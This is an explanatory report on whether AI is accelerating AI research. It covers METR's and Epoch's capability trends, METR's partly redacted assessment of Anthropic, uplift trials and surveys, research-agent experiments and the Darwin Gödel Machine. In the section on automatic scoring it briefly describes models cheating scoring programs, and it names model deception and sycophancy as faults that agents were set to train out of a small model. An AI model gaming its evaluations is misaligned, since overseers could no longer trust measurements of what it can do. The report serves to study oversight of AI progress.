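A more flexible curve can fit past scores better without predicting new ones better, so Epoch compared the curves' predictions. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and measured the errors over the following six months. It then repeated the process, adding one result at a time. Epoch also checked whether removing individual results would change which curve predicted best. It describes this check as approximate, not as a formal statistical test.

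The reasoning split performed best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. They brought a one-off jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch suggests this is because companies hadn't trained models for such restrictive conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes acceleration hard to detect.

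The three series that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. A computer can check the answers in both, which suits reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

The result is good evidence that progress accelerated in these fields, but weaker evidence of feedback. A new training method can make the line steeper once, while self-sustaining acceleration would keep making it steeper. Epoch couldn't rule out continued steepening, because several of the curves that keep bending upwards also gave good predictions. The best-performing curve also depends on knowing that reasoning models would arrive, so someone making a forecast at the start of 2024 couldn't have used it.

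### The readings from November 2026

METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, covers publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

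The models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. In one test they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are evidence that progress in coding doesn't carry over fully to choosing and judging research. They don't show how fast judgement is improving, because scores on a test that every model fails stay flat until one of them succeeds.

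METR's human completion times are another source of uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for errors in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

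An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles all the horizons without changing the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length changes the doubling time too. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, for example, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the trend would understate how quickly horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

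OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the ECI, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch's estimate is slightly lower, at 14 points a year since late 2024. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points means one every 3.7 months. The difference is small enough that it could come from the different periods, models and tests.

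Anthropic's AECI shows a much larger change. It rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and METR attributes most of this change to AI. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is clear only when the data include models Anthropic hasn't released. With public models alone, one could reasonably see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. Outsiders might therefore miss an acceleration that Anthropic can already see.

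### How long a bend can stay hidden

Even with complete data, a modest acceleration takes a long time to show. In the growth model's examples, three doublings took 6, 5.2 and 4.5 months when progress sped up, and 6, 6.7 and 7.4 months when it slowed down. A time horizon on the faster schedule would complete its second doubling only about 1.4 months earlier than one on the slower schedule, and its third about 4.3 months earlier.

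Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview two months after that. A gap of 1.4 months is shorter than the time between two such releases, so a company could produce it by delaying a launch. A gap of 4.3 months spans about two releases. Outside measurements can be further apart than the releases, since *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure a model late or skip it.

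The two horizons would also be close together. After almost 16 months, when the faster process had completed three doublings, its horizon would be about one and a half times as long as the slower one's. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* an error bar of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or nearly four doublings.

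The trend is more certain than any one horizon, because it combines many models and some errors affect all of them equally. But it may still not be certain enough to tell acceleration from slowing. Over the first three doublings, the average doubling time would be about 5.3 months in the accelerating case and 6.7 in the slowing one, each within about 12% of a steady six months. The 95% range that Ho and colleagues give for the pace of progress is wider, extending about 20% either side of their estimate.

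By the fourth doubling, the gap would be about eight and a half months, which is much easier to detect. But the accelerating process would by then have been under way for nearly 20 months, and its next doubling would take only about three and a half months. People who waited for clear evidence from the trend would have little time left to act on it.

A sudden, large acceleration would show up much sooner. If the doubling time fell from six months to three, the horizon after six months would be twice as long as under the old trend. Ho and colleagues report that their method can detect rapid accelerations. A weak feedback loop that slowly strengthens would be harder to detect.

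### Saturated tests and misleading scores

The best models also tend to be the hardest to measure, because they score near the top of tests. In the ECI equation, going from 98% to 99% on a benchmark takes a larger gain in capability than going from 50% to 60%. A few wrongly marked questions can therefore affect the estimate of a model's capability more than a real improvement does. Progress can also appear to slow down when the best models reach the top of a test, even if it hasn't.

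Time horizons have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes an attempt to measure how well OpenAI's model does without writing out its reasoning. Astra came close to the top of the test set, and its 50% horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour, a range of almost three doublings.

Adding harder tests helps, but it takes time to learn how hard they are. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. More results may also change the estimates for recent models, which matter most for detecting acceleration.

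Automatic scoring creates a different problem. METR's *Notes* summarise a study which found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A model can also cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. On Todd's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, cheating that raised success on 28-hour tasks from 41% to 50% would double the measured horizon. The trend will be too steep if newer models cheat more often and nobody removes those runs, and it may flatten merely because evaluators get better at catching cheating.

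Companies can also raise scores by training for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR published descriptions of many of its tasks, so a developer could create training material on the same subjects. Many of the tasks lasting roughly 1.5 to 3.5 hours involve cybersecurity or machine learning. A model trained this way would be better at similar work, but its horizon would exaggerate its improvement at everything else.

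Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tests are so unrealistic, and their human testers so few and unrepresentative, that we can learn almost nothing of substance about AI progress from them. He cites differences between the tests and real work that METR itself lists, such as the lack of other agents to work with and the minor consequences of mistakes. These are good reasons not to treat a twelve-hour horizon as the ability to replace someone for twelve hours. But they undermine the trend only if the gap between tests and real work changes as models improve.

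Naam argues that the gap is growing and that it also exists outside OpenAI. At Google, models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes, while the horizon inferred from ECI scores is 41 times as long. He also reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than expected from the benchmark trend.

Growth looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. The horizon at a 23% success rate therefore roughly doubled or more in seven months. Models' ability to occasionally finish long tasks may be improving faster than their reliability on short ones. If so, the horizon at any single success rate doesn't describe how quickly models are becoming useful to researchers.

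### Several causes can produce the same slope

Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to interpret a steep rise. On Anthropic's index, the model appeared to make about six months' progress in two months. But when outsiders converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale, the model was roughly on trend. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and other agentic work than Epoch's. He gives Anthropic's index more weight because he thinks those skills matter most for a feedback loop.

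Todd considers four explanations for the rise:

- It could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after falling behind.
- Anthropic may have used an unusually large amount of computing power to train the model. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was much larger.
- The model may have learned general skills, such as planning and correcting its own mistakes, that help with tasks of any length.
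- AI may have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

He thinks the first two explanations are the most plausible, but doesn't rule out the others. The explanations lead to different forecasts. A company that has caught up will probably slow to the pace of its competitors, and one that has made an exceptional investment may not be able to repeat it. If general skills are responsible, long tasks could become much easier without any change in the pace of research. Only the last explanation involves AI speeding up AI research.

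Scores from the next few models would help test the first explanation, since a fluke shouldn't recur. They would be less help in telling the other explanations apart. Naam reports that Imas and Garicano attribute much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, although their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. Finding out would require knowing how much computing power and staff time went into each model, and how much of the work AI did.

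## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research inside a company

METR had access to much of this information at Anthropic in 2026. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much AI contributed to any speedup. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

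METR's researchers looked at benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for each kind of training, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, and staff use of AI, and held about 15 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, notes that the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics and that Anthropic withheld a few pieces of information. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

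METR hadn't assumed a large acceleration. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, METR reasoned that research has diminishing returns and progress relies on growing computing power, so a marked acceleration would probably require some other input to grow very fast.

### A pace about twice as fast

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own capability index. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

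The interval covers only part of the uncertainty, because it assumes one way of analysing the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR analysed the data in other ways. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

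Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They limited this conclusion to "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can mark. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* contrasts these with "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and where progress may not have sped up as much.

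The measured acceleration also depends on the choice of baseline. METR gives reasons to think that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If its normal pace was 25% higher than the baseline, a measured acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. On the other hand, Anthropic's staff were already using AI to write code during part of the baseline period, so the comparison leaves out any help they were getting then.

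METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. It saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### Why public models could hide the change

Much of the evidence for a lasting acceleration comes from models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express lists three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

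Without those models, the scores also fit the single leap at Claude Mythos Preview that Mowshowitz described. Suppose the old pace was 13 points a year. Just after the leap, the scores could fit either a one-off jump or a doubled pace. Over the next six months, they would rise another 6.5 points if the jump was a one-off and 13 if the pace had doubled. The newest models are the best test of which happened, and Anthropic had not released them.

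Anthropic's own estimates rose as it added newer models. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in the safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. The estimate in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure was higher because it included new models Anthropic hadn't released.

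Anthropic's public reports also gave outsiders a different impression than METR got from the private ones. In August, the company told the public that AI had significantly sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

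The public wording was accurate because 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

More computing power makes models better, but it would explain the acceleration only if it had started to grow faster. If a company triples its training computation every year, its models can keep improving at the same pace. METR had Anthropic's figures for many kinds of training and is confident that the growth in computing power didn't speed up.

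*Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside online analysis of the Mythos Preview leap, had used Anthropic's overall supply of computing power to estimate that the model took around 10²⁷ operations to train. That would fit the industry's long-term trend but could still be above Anthropic's own. METR could look at the actual figures, but readers can't repeat its comparison without them.

With training computation ruled out, causes other than AI could still explain some of the acceleration. A company could hire more researchers, run more experiments, pay for better data or find a good training method by luck. METR thinks such causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI is now responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Critics who attribute the acceleration to Anthropic's spending could therefore be partly right, especially about the early months.

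AI's contribution is more uncertain than either the estimate of the pace or the guess about AI's share, because it depends on both and both are uncertain. Assuming AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, AI alone would have made progress 1.24 times as fast if the overall pace is 1.3 times what it was, 1.8 times as fast if the pace has doubled, and 2.6 times as fast if it has tripled.

Most of this help comes from people using models as assistants. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon. If METR is right, the doubling happened well before anything like full automation.

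### Bottlenecks and further acceleration

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power, for either training or experiments, would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This finding bears on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back a larger AI workforce, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle from public data. METR had much better data, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its final view. A company could also have enough computing power to do research at twice the old pace but not at four times.

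In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation from this result implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but wasn't on the project and didn't see the unredacted report.

The 1.9 is an average over about a year, so it doesn't show whether the pace rose once and then held steady or is still rising. The successive estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are weak evidence of a rising pace, because the 1.5 was a minimum, the estimates use overlapping data, and all of them lie within METR's confidence interval. The signs that some growth rates had recently risen again would be better evidence if people outside Anthropic and METR could examine them.

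Cotra also compared METR's findings with the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Automation by AI must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and days later it told them that it had.

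METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a more cautious conclusion about earlier models. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic uses as an early warning.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether any findings depended on it. METR then disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

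Someone would need these parts to check the 80% figure or to judge whether diminishing returns are about to slow the company down. The public can see how fast Anthropic's scores rose but has to trust METR's explanation for the rise.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the evidence it couldn't publish makes a stronger case than the public report does. He may be right, but METR also warns that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine all the evidence. An outsider who saw everything might therefore be less certain than Mowshowitz expects.

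Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

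This argument is reasonable for details of training methods. Accepting it also gives the company being assessed the final say over what evidence the public sees, and METR acknowledges that criticising the removals could affect its future access to companies. Bot Mutiny reports two further weaknesses in the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team also received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company, though they declined it and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

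### What randomised trials can show

METR had to infer AI's contribution after ruling out some of the other causes. A randomised trial would measure it directly by choosing by chance which tasks people could use AI for.

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they already knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

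The result is too old to show how much AI helps now, because the developers used tools from early 2025 and models have improved greatly since. It is still a reason to be cautious about people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, these developers took 119 minutes with it and thought they had taken 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

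METR then tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, and mentioned the new data in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Developers who returned from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. But many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the trial probably underestimated its effect.

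An AI company would face the same difficulty, and would also lose research time by taking AI away from its staff. It could more easily give a new model to half of its teams a few weeks early and compare their work with the other half's. This would measure the benefit of the new model over the previous one, which is closer to what the growth model requires than a comparison with no AI. Even a good trial would measure how fast people or teams work, though, and other constraints can limit a company's research.

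### What staff estimates can show

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and Anthropic's have produced large estimates. Researchers reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview in March 2026, and staff later put the gain with Claude Mythos 5 at about sixfold. By October, staff using the most capable internal model put it at about twelvefold.

METR considers the Slack polls behind the October figure very weak evidence, because staff answered them with little effort and faster employees don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR still found the surveys and interviews consistent with the company's pace having doubled.

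A 12-fold gain and a doubled pace can both be true. Suppose that AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast, that the remaining 45% takes as long as before, and that the steps have to happen one after another. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 45 days plus 55/12, or about 50 days in all:

1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2

The table gives the overall speed-up for other combinations.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 4 times as fast | 6 times as fast | 12 times as fast |
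|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 4.8 | 7.7 |

If the share of work that AI speeds up stayed at 55%, the rise in staff's estimates of that speedup from 4 to 12 times would have made the company only about 19% faster. Raising the share to 80% would make a much larger difference. Asking staff only how much faster they work doesn't measure this share, so it would help to ask which parts of a project AI still doesn't speed up.

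The example assumes that the 12-fold estimate is right. If Anthropic's staff were overestimating by the same factor as the developers in METR's trial, the real gain would be about eight-fold, and the company's speed-up at a 55% share would still be 1.9-fold. The result for the company is therefore much less sensitive to this kind of error than to the 55% share, an illustrative figure that nobody has measured.

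Surveys can also mislead in the other direction. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 used a survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR criticised this argument in a review in May, saying the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

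METR also objected that Anthropic's argument focused on whether a model could fully automate research and overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before that point. This objection now looks more important than the problems with the survey. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied partly on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the risk report also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that were not public.

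### What counts of AI's work can show

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of the company's AI research and development each model does and how independently. The share that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of the research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

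The index measures the spread of automation better than the speed of research. A rising share could mean that Claude is taking over work people used to do, or that it is doing extra work. If people lead 100 projects, as they did before, and Claude leads 35 new ones, Claude's share is 26% even though it has replaced nobody. The extra projects might be very valuable, or nobody might have thought them worth the time. Anthropic also used its own models for the ratings, so changes in the models could affect the measurement as well as the work.

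The share of code that AI writes is easier to count but less informative about research. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that larger total, people would still be writing 1.6 times as much as in 2024. At 90%, they would be writing 0.8 times as much. In either case, most of Claude's code adds to what people used to write rather than replacing it.

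Some of the additional code does work that would never have been worth an engineer's time. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on it, so it shouldn't count as four years of extra progress. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

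Records of whether the work succeeds are more informative. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic rose from 26% to 76% in six months. But another copy of Claude judged the results, and staff may have changed which tasks they gave Claude.

### The data that would help

In its May review, METR asked Anthropic for larger surveys with better framing and more detailed answer options. It also asked for other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

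The growth model that Cunningham and colleagues developed gives a way to choose among the possibilities, since each of its links needs different data:

- Estimating the return to research requires yearly figures for research staff, computing power for experiments, and algorithmic efficiency.
- To learn how research effort responds to better models, outsiders would need repeated measurements of uplift on the same kinds of work, along with the capability of the model in use each time.
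- The link from better algorithms to more capable models could come from test scores of models that used the same amount of computing power but different algorithms.

Scores for unreleased models would be especially useful if companies included the date each model finished training, because outsiders could then see a change of pace without waiting for a release. Companies could also publish growth rates instead of totals. A company that said its computing power for experiments grew 2.5-fold in a year would reveal much less than one that said how much it had or what the experiments were about.

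McCandlish's objection would still apply to the most informative figures, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency, because competitors could use them to estimate how much improvement there is to find. Independent evaluators can examine such figures privately, as METR did, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting evaluators inside their companies. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress could subpoena Anthropic for the full report, and Mowshowitz supports the idea.

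## Experiments with agents that do research or rewrite their own code

Companies get better models, new hires and extra computing power at the same time, so the effects of each are hard to separate. An experiment can hold most of these constant. Some researchers give an agent a research problem and see how far it gets without help. Others build a small program that rewrites itself, let it run for a week or two, and study the resulting program. Repeating either kind of experiment with different models could in principle show how the ability to do research, or to self-improve, changes as models get stronger.

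### Shadow evaluations

Most tests of AI research either give the agent a metric to improve or submit its papers to a conference. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that the first method doesn't test whether the agent can decide what to study and what would count as an answer. It also argues that conference reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that is accepted.

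Kirgis and colleagues therefore devised the "shadow evaluation". They give an agent the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade what the agent writes. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that new data differed from earlier data. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, graphics chips for experiments, and open access to the internet. On a six-point scale, Claude's paper on personas scored 2 ("reject") and its paper on tables scored 1 ("strong reject").

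The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses also seemed reasonable to the researchers, and were similar to the researchers' own starting hypotheses.

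The agents tested those hypotheses on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets and gave up on the hypotheses too soon when they ran into difficulty. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The one working on tables dropped all its early ideas within fourteen hours and then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because the agent had tried only a few signals.

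Both agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts. In about fifteen rounds of revision, their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started over, although both had more than half of their $3,000 left. They also lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

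Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol improved on the earlier result by finding a dataset with real changes in it, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and otherwise failed in much the same ways. The failures are therefore unlikely to come only from Anthropic's model or its scaffold.

The sample was very small, at two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the project's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that self-improvement would soon lead to runaway superintelligence. The agents also had to produce a paper, and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. These problems limit how far the result applies to other kinds of research, though they don't make it likely that the papers were actually good.

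A single result also can't show how fast agents are improving. The closest thing to a comparison is a set of trial runs in which Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning. Its literature reviews and writing were much worse, but the main failures were the same. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Fable 5, whose abilities in AI research Anthropic had deliberately limited. If scores rose from model to model, forecasters would learn more from that trend than from the two rejections.

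### Tasks with a score to improve

Agents do far better when someone else has defined success. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The new model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

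Anthropic warns that real training wouldn't speed up by nearly this much, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was. But every model gets the same task, so the comparison between them is informative. The results are a rare example of a measured trend across successive models in work that AI researchers do.

A larger experiment tested whether agents could invent methods as well as speed up code. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known faults of language models to fix, such as deceiving users or telling them what they want to hear. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault at the same time. Each copy read the literature, proposed a way to train the fault out of a small model, and ran the training for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. A separate program then scored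 the result. The agents could see one another's scores and code, and continued for up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new training had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these results, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing the fault in only one setting. A method that closed 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. A method that closed 40% on one and nothing on the other would score zero.

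The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human proposal on every one, after 6.4 hours on average.

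Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their proposals. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably contributed to it. In 30 further runs, the agents started from a human proposal and did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Both groups of agents had read the same published research, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless.

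One part of the study comes close to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one brought the early version's safety score to 65%. The version Anthropic released, which had received full safety training, scored 72%. However, the early version had already received some of that training, and the score covers only the ten faults. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extended training on other tasks.

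### Why a fixed score matters so much

Claude Opus 4.8 failed both shadow evaluations but beat the human proposals in the study of known faults. Since the same model produced both results, the difference must come mostly from the tasks.

A reliable score lets an agent make up for poor judgement with many attempts. Suppose that only 1 in 100 of its ideas is any good. If it can try 150 ideas and recognise a good one when it appears, it has about a 78% chance of finding at least one:

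1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

If 1% of an agent's ideas are good and it can't tell which, the one it picks has only a 1% chance of being good. The fault-fixing agents could test an idea in half an hour and get a numerical score, but the agents in the shadow evaluations had no such score. Their AI reviewers mentioned many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints, and the agents treated them all alike.

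Better reviewers might therefore help agents with open-ended research too. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use AI reviews to train agents, if the reviews are accurate. But both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment couldn't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good paper.

Anthropic has also tried to measure models' judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a member of staff had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the person's choice. It preferred the model's answer 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. At 127 moments when the person had made a good decision, it preferred the models' answers only about 20%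 of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence that judgement is improving, but in general the models don't yet choose better than researchers do.

How much we can learn from these results about recursive self-improvement depends on what AI research mostly consists of. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If that's right, much of the work is scored or could be, and the training-code trend is a reasonable guide to it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much work at leading companies depends on open-ended research. If a lot of it does, human judgement would remain the bottleneck even if progress on scored tasks were very rapid.

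### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the experiments described so far, the agent works on something other than itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the agent tries to improve its own code. It makes a change and then tests it, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a change was useful before making it.

The system begins with a single agent, which consists of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a simple scaffold. The scaffold has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each round then goes as follows:

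1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the agents so far. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes this feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the best agents attempt up to 200.
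5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Part of the gap between the two final Polyglot scores probably comes from choosing the agent that happened to do best on those 50 tasks.

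Most of the improvements were sensible engineering. The agents learned to view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a model choose the best attempt. Keeping poor agents in the archive also helped. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether self-improvement was responsible for the gains by running a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. A version that had no archive and always modified the latest agent also did worse. These comparisons are among the clearest evidence that a gain in one round can help a system make gains in later rounds.

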